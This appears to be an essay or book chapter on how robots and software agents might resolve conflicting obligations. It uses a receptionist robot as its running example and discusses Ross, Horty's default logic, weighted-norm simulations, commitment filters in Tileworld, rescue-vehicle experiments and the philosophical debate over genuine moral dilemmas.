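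Everyone who uses the lobby is sometimes the person at the desk and sometimes the person at the door. They would gladly agree to let emergencies interrupt them and make couriers wait, because each emergency that gets through saves 17 points on the original penalties. This agreement is a threshold on p, which is what the penalties gave us at the start. Where people can reach such an agreement, the robot's designers can put both demands on one scale without violating anyone's values. It is much less clear what the agreement would be between candour and kindness, when the same applicant wants both.

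## Ranking rules and letting exceptions override them

Designers need to know less to rank a robot's rules than to score them on a scale. They may not know how many points to assign to helping a collapsed colleague and still be sure that it takes priority over chatting about the weather. On this view, the robot's two rules express prima facie obligations, and a priority ordering determines which one prevails, leaving the robot with one all-things-considered ought.

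In 1930, Ross listed duties of fidelity (keeping promises and telling the truth), reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not harming others. He thought the duty not to harm was generally more binding than the duty to do good, and he gave promises a good deal of weight. If keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else, he did not think it self-evident that one should break it. But he saw no general rule for comparing the strength of duties and, quoting Aristotle, said that the decision rests with perception.

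His examples show that a ranking fixed in advance can give the wrong answer. We should break a trivial promise to prevent a serious accident, but it is not obvious that we should break a promise to produce one extra unit of good. Ranking "keep promises" below "help people" gets the second case wrong, and ranking it above gets the first wrong. Designers can write narrower rules, so that a fixed order suits every case the rules cover, or they can let the order depend on the situation.

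### Two acceptable sets of rules

The philosopher John Horty developed a logic that allows both responses, in "Reasoning with Moral Conflicts" (2003) and the book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). It uses default rules, which yield their conclusions unless something defeats them. The receptionist robot has two:

- Rule 1: if a conversation is under way, carry on with it.
- Rule 2: if someone has arrived, respond.

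The facts are that a conversation is under way, that someone has arrived, and that the robot cannot both carry on and respond. The robot has to decide which rules to accept, so we go through the possible sets one at a time. Relative to a given set, a rule binds if it passes three tests. Its condition must hold, the facts and the accepted rules must not imply the opposite of its conclusion, and no higher-ranked rule whose condition holds may point the other way. A set is acceptable if the rules in it are exactly the rules that bind relative to it. (Horty's term for such a set is a "proper scenario".)

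| Rules the robot accepts | Rules that then bind | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 and 2 | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | yes |
| both | neither | no |

Accepting neither rule fails because nothing then blocks either one. Accepting both fails because the robot cannot both carry on and respond, and the resulting contradiction implies the negation of every statement, including both conclusions. That leaves two acceptable sets, one containing only the rule to carry on and the other containing only the rule to respond.

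Now suppose the designers add "a person in distress comes first":

- Rule 3: if someone who has arrived is in distress, respond.

They rank rule 3 above rule 1. When the newcomer is in distress, the robot can no longer accept rule 1 alone, because rule 3 outranks it and conflicts with it. The only acceptable set consists of rules 2 and 3, so the robot ought to respond. When the newcomer is a courier, rule 3 does not apply and there are again two acceptable sets. Ranking rule 1 above rule 2 settles that case as well. Under the full order, the robot should finish with the person it is talking to unless somebody is in trouble.

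In Horty's logic, unlike in standard logic, learning that the newcomer is in distress removes the conclusion "carry on". One step of the argument that logic is not enough therefore doesn't apply to Horty's logic, although the robot still relies on a ranking of rules that somebody had to supply.

### If nobody has ranked the rules

Horty gives two accounts of what the robot ought to do about the courier if the designers never ranked rule 1 against rule 2. On the conflict account, the robot ought to do whatever at least one acceptable set supports. It therefore ought to carry on and also ought to respond, and it will fail to do one of them. On the disjunctive account, it ought to do only what every acceptable set supports. Neither act has the support of every set, but "carry on or respond" does, so the robot ought to do one or the other.

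The conflict account has to avoid a trap that Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, call normative explosion. Standard logics of obligation let us combine "the robot ought to carry on" and "the robot ought to respond" into "the robot ought to do both". They also say that if an act is obligatory, so is everything that follows from it. Since doing both is impossible, everything follows from it, and the robot ought to set fire to the lobby. Horty's account blocks the first step. No acceptable set contains both acts, so it never follows that the robot ought to do both. (Logicians have built other systems that tolerate conflicts by giving up one or another of these principles.)

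On both accounts, the robot may choose either act but does wrong if it freezes. They differ over what is true afterwards. If the robot carries on, the conflict account implies that it failed to do something it ought to have done. On the disjunctive account, it did all it ought to have done, so any apology to the courier has to rest on the weaker fact that he had a claim on its attention. Under Ross's distinction, that claim is enough for an apology, though this would not satisfy somebody who thinks that both oughts survive the choice.

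### A vacuum cleaner that interrupts a phone call

Kasenberg and Scheutz applied these ideas to a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that works in two rooms while a human wanders between them and makes messes. The simulation is a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state and the probability of each result. The robot has up to four norms, each with a weight. The researchers wrote the norms in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with expressions such as "at all future times" and "until".

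| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all the rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to humans while they are speaking | 5 |
| Avoid damage to yourself | 200 |
| Do not injure humans or allow them to come to harm | 40,000 |

At every time step, the robot chooses an action and decides, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it. Suspending a norm for one step adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The program multiplies penalties by 0.99 for each step that passes, so later ones count slightly less. The robot follows the plan with the lowest expected total penalty.

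Even with cleaning as its only norm, the robot cannot fully comply, because the human keeps making messes and the battery runs down. It sometimes suspends the norm to recharge, since a flat battery would stop it from cleaning permanently. In another scenario, it finds a puddle that would damage it but will dry up in three steps. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, or about 2.97, and vacuuming carries a penalty of 200, so it waits. If it finds broken glass and cannot warn the human, ignoring the glass for one step carries a penalty of at least 5,001, because there is a one-in-eight chance that the human will walk in. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass, even though this damages it.

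The last scenario is close to the receptionist case. The robot finds broken glass while the human is on the phone in the other room, and this time it can give a warning. Reaching the human takes one step, and there is a 0.8 chance that the call will still be going on, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8, or 3.96. After the warning, the robot leaves the glass on the floor forever, for a penalty of 1 per step, which adds up to 100 with discounting. The total of 103.96 is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call.

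That seems the right thing to do, but it doesn't follow from the order of the norms. If we change the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.995, the penalty for leaving the glass on the floor rises from 100 to 200. The total penalty for warning the human and leaving the glass is then nearly 204, so the robot should vacuum up the glass. The norms keep the same weights and order, yet the lowest norm, about clean floors, now outweighs the norm about damage. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

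In their original proposal, the agent would satisfy the highest-priority norms first and use weights only to choose among norms of equal priority. The simulated robot uses weights throughout, and the paper leaves strict ranking to future work. The computation the method requires also grows quickly with the number of norms. Four norms give 16 combinations of keeping and suspending to consider alongside each action, and twenty would give more than a million.

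### Learning the order from a judge

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed a machine that uses a strict ranking and learns it from criticism. The proposal combines Horty's logic with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Dargasz (2025) reports a first working version in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*.

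Dargasz's agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge in a simulated world of square tiles. People sometimes fall into the water, and they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, it pushes them in. It can learn two default rules: if someone is on the bridge, do not push anyone off, and if someone is in the water, rescue them.

The agent detects conflicts between these obligations itself by listing the next actions that would comply with each one. If no action appears on both lists, the obligations conflict. Suppose the agent is on the bridge, with one person on the tile directly below it and another drowning near the lower shore. The rule against pushing excludes only a step down, so the agent may still move left, right or up, stay where it is, or try to pull someone out. The duty to rescue permits only the next step on the route the agent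 has learned for reaching the drowning person. That step is down, so no action satisfies both obligations.

Before it has a ranking, the agent finds two acceptable sets of rules, just as the receptionist robot did, and picks one at random. Dargasz included the random choice so that the agent would not end up like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally tempting piles of hay. (The thesis states Horty's two accounts of unranked conflicts the wrong way round, but the agent itself follows the disjunctive one.)

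After the agent acts, a "moral judge" may object. The judge names the obligation the agent should have met and the fact behind it, such as "rescue, because someone is in the water". The agent adds this as a rule if it does not already have it, and ranks it above every rule it has just acted on. In the experiments the judge was a program, which taught the agent to put rescue first. Dargasz hopes people will eventually do the judging.

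In 1,000 test runs, the agent delivered every package and made a rescue in all 631 runs in which anyone ended up in the water. It detected 44 conflicts and pushed somebody off the bridge 44 times, though it also rescued the people it pushed.

Dargasz compared it with an agent that had learned from a single reward combining delivery, rescue and not pushing, as in the weighing approach described earlier. That agent waited for the bridge to clear before going to the rescue, and it saved everybody without pushing anyone.

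The weighing agent behaved better in these results, but Dargasz argues that it had learned to rely on something a real robot could not count on, which is that people in this simulation always stay afloat long enough for the agent to wait. The judge did not know how long anyone could stay afloat, and "rescue first" is a sensible policy without that knowledge. That is a fair defence of the judge, but a poor reason to build a machine that could not use the information if it had it. The conflict also arose partly because the duty to rescue was defined so that even a moment's wait violated it.

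Dargasz concedes much of this. The agent's rules refer to facts but not probabilities, so it will push somebody off a bridge to attempt a rescue that is unlikely to succeed. In a version where people in the water had a 30 per cent chance of drowning at each step, the agent failed to save the drowning person in most runs. Dargasz compares the problem to the objection that strict moral rules are fanatical because they forbid torturing a terrorist even to find a bomb that will kill thousands.

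Dargasz says in the agent's favour that its behaviour never changes abruptly for a morally trivial reason. An agent that weighs, by contrast, might reverse its policy when the chance of drowning goes from 0.10 to 0.11. The receptionist robot does something similar when p passes 2/19. But at that point the two acts have the same expected penalty, so it matters very little which one the robot picks. The sudden switch is therefore worrying mainly if the penalties are wrong.

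The receptionist still needs a threshold under a strict ranking. Rule 3 applies if the newcomer is in distress, but the robot has only a probability, p, that this is so. If any chance of distress triggers the rule, the robot will interrupt its conversation for every courier. The ranking doesn't determine how high p must be, so the designers will have to compare the two kinds of mistake, much as they did when they assigned penalties.

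### Speedy and the selenium

In Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942), a robot's makers have altered the ranking of its rules. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are in strict order. A robot must not harm a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey orders, unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium and find it circling the deposit, which is in a volcanic area full of caustic vapours. Speedy is circling because the order was casual and its makers had given the Third Law extra weight to protect an expensive model.

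Under the Laws as written, Speedy should fetch the selenium and suffer the damage, because an order outranks self-protection. It circles instead because the two laws have come to act like opposing forces. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the deposit with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 20 divided by its distance in metres. At ten metres the push is only 2, so Speedy moves closer. At two metres the push is 10, so it retreats. At five metres the two cancel out, so it keeps circling at that distance. A firmer order with a strength of 10 would move the circle in to two metres, but Speedy still would not reach the selenium.

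A machine can get stuck circling, as Speedy does, if it adds up the forces at each moment without evaluating where the resulting path leads. Most forms of weighing avoid this. Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot weighs whole plans against each other, so it would either fetch the selenium or stay away. Circling is worse than going home because it exposes Speedy to the vapours and still leaves the engineers without selenium.

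Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, blame the deadlock on poor communication. Powell complains that Donovan put no urgency into the order, and Donovan replies that it was "pure routine", but the base needed the selenium to restore its power. If Donovan had said that their lives could depend on it, the First Law would have applied and Speedy would have gone in. Speedy could also have asked, but it only quotes Gilbert and Sullivan to the engineers, and Asimov never explains why a conflict between two laws should stop a robot from conversing but not from moving. In the dialogue that Briggs and colleagues think should have taken place, Speedy reports the vapours and says that it will probably suffer damage, Donovan explains that he and Powell may die without the selenium, and Speedy proceeds.

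A ranking is useless to a machine that doesn't know which of its rules apply. "Runaround" supports this up to a point, since one of the engineers breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger, which brings in the First Law. But better communication would not have repaired Speedy. Suppose the errand had been routine and Donovan had said so clearly. The order would still have pulled Speedy forward and the danger would still have pushed him back, exactly as before, and he would have gone on circling.

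Talking can also reveal that the robot has no obligation to meet a demand. Briggs and colleagues describe a care-home robot that follows a resident to her room when it was supposed to stay available in the common area. They want robots to check, before accepting a command, whether it falls within their role and whether carrying it out would violate a norm. If a stranger tells the receptionist robot to carry his shopping, the robot doesn't need to rank that command against its conversation.

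### Ties, circles and changing ranks

Ranking rules cannot determine whom to help first when two people walk in together, both in distress, because the same rule applies to each and cannot outrank itself. Narrower rules sometimes help. Dargasz suggests keeping a general duty to rescue living beings, adding one rule for people and another for animals, and ranking the rule for people above the other two. But this does not settle whom to rescue first when two people are in the water at the same time. In the simulation, the judge expected the agent to go first to whoever had fallen in first, but the agent went to whoever was nearest. Its training had rewarded it for getting people out of the water quickly, and that reward broke the tie in a way the designer had not intended.

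Defenders of ranking can reply that a coin flip is enough to break a tie. On the disjunctive account, a robot that helps one of the two people has done everything it ought to do, provided it could not help both. This seems right as advice about what to do. But if both obligations survive the conflict, the account leaves out what the robot still owed the person left waiting, and a priority ordering cannot determine whether both survive.

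Circular rankings are more dangerous, and a machine that learns from a judge can acquire them by accident. Suppose that on Monday the receptionist robot keeps talking while a colleague collapses at the door, and the judge tells it to rank rule 2 above rule 1. On Tuesday it breaks off for a courier, and the judge tells it to rank rule 1 above rule 2. Dargasz's published algorithm adds rankings and never removes any, so each rule now outranks the other. By Horty's test, each then defeats the other whenever both apply. The only acceptable set is the empty one, so the robot has no obligation to either visitor. Further correction doesn't help, because the algorithm can only rank the judge's rule above rules the robot has just acted on, and in this case there are none.

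The judge was not being inconsistent. On Monday somebody had collapsed, but the robot recorded only that someone had arrived. Once it can recognise distress, rule 3 covers Monday's case, rule 1 can stay above rule 2 for couriers, and the circle is gone. This is better than rejecting any new ranking that would complete a circle, which would keep whichever verdict happened to come first. A circle is often a sign that the robot's description of its situation leaves out something that matters. But the three norms that outvoted each other in a circle earlier did so with every fact held fixed, so a fuller description would not have helped. Anyone who turns those majorities into a priority ordering must overrule one of them, and the majorities themselves give no reason to pick one over another.

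The remaining possibility is to let the order change with the situation. In Horty's variable priority theories, a default rule can have a ranking as its conclusion. The robot might have the rules "if the newcomer is in distress, rule 2 outranks rule 1" and "if the first visitor is in distress, rule 1 outranks rule 2". This partly answers Ross's objection, because a promise can now rank above helping people in one case and below it in another.

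If both visitors are in distress, the two ranking rules disagree, and the robot needs a further rule to rank them. Lawyers face the same problem. A newer statute usually prevails over an older one, and in the United States a valid federal statute prevails over a state one. When an old federal statute conflicts with a new state one, lawyers resolve the disagreement between these principles with a third, which ranks federal authority above date. The robot has a finite number of rules, so its series of rankings must also end. It gets a single answer if the last disagreement has a ranking, and otherwise it is again left with two acceptable sets.

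Ross could accept most of this approach. Dargasz's judge looks at a particular case and says which duty was more pressing, which is what Ross thought people have to do. He would object to the next step, in which the agent turns one verdict into a ranking for every situation with the same recorded facts. Designers can add exceptions to prevent the mistakes this causes, but the more they add, the closer the ranking comes to a list of individual verdicts, which doesn't help with cases that aren't on it.

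A ranking that depends on the facts can also change while the robot is acting. The robot might turn to the newcomer because he looks ill, turn back when the first visitor bursts into tears, and turn round again when the newcomer has to sit down on the floor. Each turn would be correct under the ranking at that moment, but neither visitor would get any help.

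## Keeping a commitment when a new demand arrives

The robot that turns back and forth between two distressed visitors has a fault that *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (Muraven, 2017) describes in general terms. Progress towards one goal can set another back, and a machine that then switches to the other goal undoes what it has just achieved. Suppose each visitor needs three minutes of help, and loses a minute of progress for every minute he is neglected because he forgets where he was. If the robot always serves whoever is further behind, it helps the first visitor for a minute, then helps the newcomer for a minute while the first slips back to where he began, and so on. After an hour, neither visitor has made more than a minute of progress. If the robot finished with one visitor before turning to the other, it would be free in six minutes.

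To do that, the robot only has to treat the conversation as a decision it has already made, which a new arrival does not normally reopen. It doesn't need scores or a ranking of its rules. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed this view of commitment in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), and *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned it into a design for artificial agents.

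### How a plan narrows the options

Thinking takes time, and the world can change while an agent is thinking. If forty people enter the lobby in an hour and the robot considers each one for thirty seconds, it spends twenty minutes of that hour deliberating, and some of those people will have left before it decides.

A plan reduces how much an agent has to deliberate. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting can stop asking whether to go and start working out how to get there. She can ignore anything that would make her miss it, and she can take her attendance for granted when she plans the rest of her day. In the design that Bratman and colleagues propose, a "compatibility filter" checks each new option against the agent's existing plans. The agent considers an option that fits and drops one that doesn't without further thought, unless the incompatible option triggers a second mechanism,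 the "filter override". In that case the agent weighs the option against its plan, and may still keep the plan.

The wording of the plan affects how much the filter removes. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, someone who plans to buy a book can still spend all her cash at lunch, unless she has also decided to pay for the book in cash. A robot that plans to "answer this visitor's question" can sign for a parcel on the way, whereas one that plans to "talk to this visitor without a break" can't. Designers who want fewer conflicts should therefore commit the robot to results and leave the means open for as long as possible.

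A robot with a filter settles most conflicts between the two rules without deliberating. It relies on a decision it made earlier, which supplies what deduction did not. That decision favours the first visitor only because he came first, so it does not help when two people arrive together. It also favours him however little he needs, the same problem as with the committee whose members could veto any change. Whether the robot reconsiders when a later visitor needs more depends on what the override lets through.

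### What has to get through

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had worked on the opposite problem twenty years earlier. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) asked how a mind that does roughly one thing at a time could serve many needs. The simplest answer is a queue, in which a new goal waits until the current one is finished. Simon thought a queue would work if the goals together took up only a small part of the available time and each arose well before it became critical. Hunger usually meets the second condition, since it starts long before starvation. A courier can also wait for a while, but a colleague who has collapsed needs help immediately.

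Simon argued that a system must be interruptible to meet needs that cannot wait. This requires a process that monitors for such needs more or less continuously while the main work goes on, and that can make the system set that work aside, either for good or until the emergency is over. The robot has only one voice, but its camera can watch the door while it talks. It also needs a record of where the conversation stopped so that it can resume without starting over.

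Simon connected interruption with emotion because sudden loud noises and similar shocks both interrupt what a person is doing and arouse the body. *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) attributes the disturbance to motives more generally, since a newly triggered motive can disrupt the processes that other motives have started. Sloman (1990) agreed that emotions may emerge from the behaviour a system needs to survive in the real world, and said that he and Croucher had argued this. The design problem is the same whether or not a robot's interruptions count as emotions. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) describes a filter with a variable threshold, which a motive passes only if it is insistent enough. A receptionist robot could raise its threshold while talking to someone in tears and lower it while talking about the weather.

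Commitments also have to end. A robot that never breaks off a conversation could spend the whole afternoon with one talkative visitor. Simon lists four reasons to stop working on a goal: the agent has achieved it, has come close enough, has used up the time it allowed, or has tried every method it knows. Muraven adds fatigue. He argues that people's effort to suppress other goals weakens the longer they pursue one, which makes them more likely to switch and keeps them from pursuing any goal to excess. He recommends building something similar into machines, but his evidence comes from human psychology and he did not test the idea on a machine.

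### Bold and cautious agents

Bratman and colleagues call an agent bold when it ignores an option that conflicts with its plan, and cautious when it stops to reconsider. Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment and has brought a new picture tube to fix a blank screen. If she arrives to find that somebody has turned the contrast down, reconsidering is worthwhile because turning a knob is much cheaper than replacing a tube. If she finds instead that the old tube is repairable, she may think hard and conclude that a repair is slightly better, but she would have done better to install the new tube at once and go on to her next job. If she finds a spare tube of another kind and ignores it, she may miss a small improvement that would have taken almost no thought.

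No design avoids all these mistakes. Bratman and colleagues note that if Rosie reconsidered exactly when a change of plan would be worth the trouble, she might as well adopt the new option straight away, since there would be nothing left to decide. Making her less likely to reconsider for nothing also makes her more likely to miss a worthwhile change.

How bold an agent should be is partly an empirical question. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested it in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by reaching them. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes three types of agent in the experiment. Cautious agents reconsidered their target at every tick, bold ones reconsidered only after finishing with the hole they were heading for, and a third type reconsidered after a fixed number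 of ticks. The bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering, and the cautious ones did best when it changed very fast. Performance also depended on how much information the agents had and how reliably their actions worked.

Martha Pollack, one of the designers of Tileworld, ran a larger version of the experiment in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. She combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent did better than the least committed one at every rate of change, although the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest world or the fastest. The advantage grew as the world sped up, then shrank. Pollack explains that a faster world has two opposing effects. An agent loses more by stopping to think, but it also completes a smaller share of its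 tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more.

Pollack's committed agent never fell behind, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents did in very fast worlds. This may be because Pollack's filter had an override that let through any option that looked important enough, while Kinny and Georgeff's agents reconsidered on a timetable, regardless of what had appeared. Cariani objects to timetables for this reason and would rather call the bold agents stubborn.

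In an earlier experiment, Pollack and Marc Ringuette used a very simple override. The agent reconsidered only if a new hole was worth more than its current target by at least a set margin. A margin would also stop the receptionist robot from turning back and forth between visitors. Suppose it scores the first visitor's need at 5 and the newcomer's at 6, then the first visitor's rises to 7 and the newcomer's to 8. A robot that always serves the higher score turns three times. A robot that requires a lead of more than 3 stays with the first visitor, but it still goes at once to someone whose need scores 20.

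Cariani points out a problem with using such scores outside a game. In Tileworld the agent can see how many points a hole is worth. Elsewhere, working out how desirable an option is can take as much effort as deliberating about it, and then the filter saves no effort. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect the agent can assess with almost no effort. Blood on a sleeve or a shout for help would justify reconsidering. But someone whose colleague has collapsed in the car park may look much like a courier, and a robot that relies on such obvious signs will miss the emergency unless it asks her what she wants.

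### A rescue vehicle with an assigned victim

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares agents that keep commitments with agents that weigh outcomes. In its simulation, a user tells a rescue vehicle to save a particular victim, and the vehicle may come across others on the way. The world is a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, five 4-by-4 hazard zones and a safe haven in one corner. The vehicle has room for two victims and has to reach each one within 45 units of time. Entering a hazard cell violates a norm. Five agents ran through the same 1,000 generated scenarios, first with a penalty of five extra time units for entering a hazard cell and then without it.

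All five agents start with the same plan for reaching the assigned victim but differ in what makes them depart from it. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each completed the assigned rescue.

| Agent | When it changes its plan | With time penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | never | 0.726 | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | to pick up another victim, if this raises utility | lowest of the five | 0.633 |
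| Deontic | to stay out of a hazard zone, but never to pick up another victim | 0.813 | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian-Deontic | to pick up another victim, if this raises utility and the norm allows it | low | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | as above, if it can also still reach the assigned victim in time | 0.812 | 0.811 |

The three agents that consider other victims do so only if they have a free seat and the victim is within five cells and outside the hazard zones. The Dutiful agent may make only one such extra rescue per mission. The Deontic agent checks its next move against the alternatives and replaces it if another move better respects the norm. The Deontic agent and the two below it in the table never entered a hazard zone.

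One of the paper's examples shows how the rules differ. The user assigns the vehicle to John, and on the way it passes near Sheila. The Utilitarian and Utilitarian-Deontic agents both divert to Sheila, the first through the hazards and the second around them, and neither reaches John in time. The Dutiful agent calculates that John would die if it diverted, so it goes to him first and then picks up a third victim, Max.

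The Dutiful agent also rescued the most victims when the time penalty applied. Without the penalty, it rescued an average of 1.540 victims, compared with 1.361 for the Utilitarian-Deontic agent. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a part of moral behaviour separate from weighing outcomes and obeying norms.

Some of these figures follow almost directly from the set-up. No two cells are more than 38 moves apart, so an agent that drives straight to its victim always arrives within 45 units if hazards do not slow it down, which explains the Amoral agent's perfect score. Five hazard zones placed at random, with some overlap, would cover about 18 per cent of the grid, and the Deontic and Dutiful agents failed in about 19 per cent of scenarios. Most of these failures therefore probably occurred because the victim was inside a hazard zone, which these agents will not enter.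 The Dutiful agent evidently ranks its commitment to John below its norm about hazards, which is an odd priority for a rescue vehicle.

The weighing agents had a more serious handicap. They calculate utility as 100 points for each victim rescued and 50 for each one on board, minus 100 for each death, minus hazard exposure and time. The formula has no term for the assigned victim. They also look ahead only to the next pickup, and they compare their utility at that point with their present utility rather than with what they would achieve by driving on. Picking up someone five moves away adds 50 points and subtracts 5 for time, so they will nearly always do it. If John dies ten moves later because of the diversion, the calculation doesn't include his death.

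An agent that maximised the number of people rescued could not do worse at this than a more restricted copy of itself. Yet the Utilitarian-Deontic agent did worse than the Dutiful one, which suggests that it weighed its options badly, not that weighing options conflicts with keeping a commitment. The Dutiful agent's limit of one extra rescue may also have helped, because it keeps the second seat free for John, whereas the Utilitarian-Deontic agent can fill both seats before it reaches him. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues did not test this limit separately from the check on John's deadline, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 0.507 to 0.811 came from each. The experiment does show that a simple check on the assigned task greatly improves an agent that can't see far ahead.

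### A principle or a cost

In this simulation, a better utility function could also keep the vehicle committed to John, by treating the commitment as one more term to weigh. Suppose the vehicle looks ahead to the end of the mission and gets a bonus for saving him. Under the formula, each person saved is worth 200 points, 100 for the rescue and 100 for the death avoided. If a diversion would save one other person and lose John, the totals are equal apart from time and hazards, so a modest bonus keeps the vehicle on course. The bonus has to exceed 200 if the diversion would save two others, and 600 if it would save all four. A vehicle with a bonus comfortably above 600 would therefore refuse every diversion that would lead to John's death, as the Dutiful agent does.

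With a bonus of 300, the vehicle would stay with John when it could save two others instead, but leave him when it could save three. Many people would prefer that to a vehicle that stays with John however many others it could save. The Dutiful agent has a filter but no override, which would be worse in the lobby than on the grid. Suppose the first visitor needs three more minutes and has to leave in ten. A receptionist robot built like the Dutiful agent could break off to sign for a parcel, which takes one minute, but not to help a collapsed colleague, which takes twenty.

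The bonus does not fully replace a commitment, however, because a vehicle that uses it has to forecast the end of the mission every time it passes somebody. The filter was meant to avoid that work. For an agent with limited time, then, commitment is a policy about when to deliberate, not just another number to weigh. But the usual reason for adopting the policy is that it leads to better results, as it did in Tileworld. Bratman's 1987 account is compatible with this, since he judged unreflective habits of reconsidering by their consequences and called a particular refusal to reconsider rational if it came from a good habit. In a later paper on the stability of intention, he argued that this two-tier approach needs restrictions for reflective people, but conjectured that an unrestricted version might suit artificial planners.

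On that view, commitment is a distinct part of the machine's design but has no separate justification, and the faster the machine thinks, the less it needs commitment. The receptionist robot can compare 1 + 19p with 3 almost instantly, but the filter saves it from having to estimate p for everyone who comes in.

This seems right about plans, but the robot may also have made the first visitor a promise by telling him "I'll find out for you", and he may have let his taxi go because of it. Ross thought that a promise binds even when breaking it would do slightly more good, whereas an agent can drop a private plan without owing anyone an apology. Saving time for deliberation doesn't explain why promises bind in this way. The filter also stops the robot from considering the newcomer, but he still has a claim on the robot's attention, because he is at the desk and the rule about responding to anyone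 who arrives applies to him.

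## The case that some dilemmas are genuine

The visitor who let his taxi go and the newcomer at the desk each have a claim on the robot. Ross would call both claims prima facie obligations and deny that the robot ought, all things considered, to meet both. Kant and John Stuart Mill also assumed that an adequate moral theory leaves no room for genuine dilemmas. Since the 1960s, a number of philosophers have held instead that there are genuine dilemmas, in which an agent fails to do something it ought to have done whichever act it chooses.

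The hardest example for their opponents comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that she must choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, the guards will kill both.

Weighing the two obligations gives a tie if she values her children equally. A priority ordering does not help, because both obligations come from the same rule, that a mother must protect her child. She also has no earlier commitment to one child that she could keep. More information might give her a reason to choose one child, such as a better chance of surviving the camp, but it is hard to believe that this would cancel what she owed to the other.

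Ordinary life produces less terrible cases, because most people have several roles at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defence lawyer whose client has told her where a body lies. The dead person's family has a claim to know, but the client has a claim on the lawyer's silence. It is implausible that the duties of a job always outrank the duties everyone has, or the reverse. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, argues against genuine dilemmas. He grants that obligations can and do conflict, but denies that two conflicting obligations can both be what a person ought to do, all things considered.

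### An obligation that outlasts the choice

Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that both obligations can survive a conflict in "Ethical Consistency" (1965), and Marcus gave a version of it in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980). The argument starts from how people feel after they choose. Suppose Sartre's student joins the Free French. He will feel guilty about abandoning his mother, and that guilt will be appropriate. If he had stayed with her, he would have felt guilty about not fighting, just as appropriately. But guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, so the student does wrong whichever he chooses.

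Williams's contrast between beliefs and obligations supports the view that some dilemmas are genuine. If the robot's floor sensor turns out to be faulty, the robot can delete the reading and lose nothing. But if it decides to carry on with the first visitor, the newcomer's claim remains, because the decision doesn't show that the claim was a mistake. That would explain why the robot owes him an apology.

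### Two routes to a contradiction

Some opponents reply that the idea of a genuine dilemma is incoherent. OA and OB alone do not contradict each other, but we can derive a contradiction in two ways if we add some standard principles of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

As before, O stands for "the robot ought to", A for carrying on the conversation without a break, B for responding to the newcomer now, and ¬ for "not". We also use C for "the robot can", & for "and", and → for "if … then". Lines 1 to 3 describe the receptionist case as a genuine dilemma. The first route then adds two principles.

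| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OA | the dilemma |
| 2 | OB | the dilemma |
| 3 | ¬C(A & B) | the dilemma |
| 4 | (OA & OB) → O(A & B) | agglomeration: if an agent ought to do each of two acts, it ought to do both |
| 5 | O(A & B) → C(A & B) | "ought" implies "can" |
| 6 | O(A & B) | from 1, 2 and 4 |
| 7 | ¬O(A & B) | from 3 and 5 |

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. The second route also starts from lines 1 to 3 but uses neither of those principles. It needs one more symbol, □, for "it is physically necessary that".

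| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | □(B → ¬A) | from 3 |
| 9 | □(B → ¬A) → (OB → O¬A) | inheritance: if an act is obligatory, so is whatever it requires |
| 10 | O¬A | from 2, 8 and 9 |
| 11 | OA → ¬O¬A | deontic consistency: an act and its omission are not both obligatory |
| 12 | ¬O¬A | from 1 and 11 |

This time lines 10 and 12 contradict each other. The robot can respond only by breaking off, so if it ought to respond, it ought to break off. But it also ought to carry on, so by deontic consistency it is not the case that it ought to break off.

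McConnell gives two reasons for accepting agglomeration, the principle that someone who ought to do each of several things ought to do all of them. The first is that the principle sounds right. The second is that obligation resembles necessity, and if two statements are each necessarily true, so is their conjunction. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because necessary truths are all true and so can't conflict, whereas obligations often go unmet.

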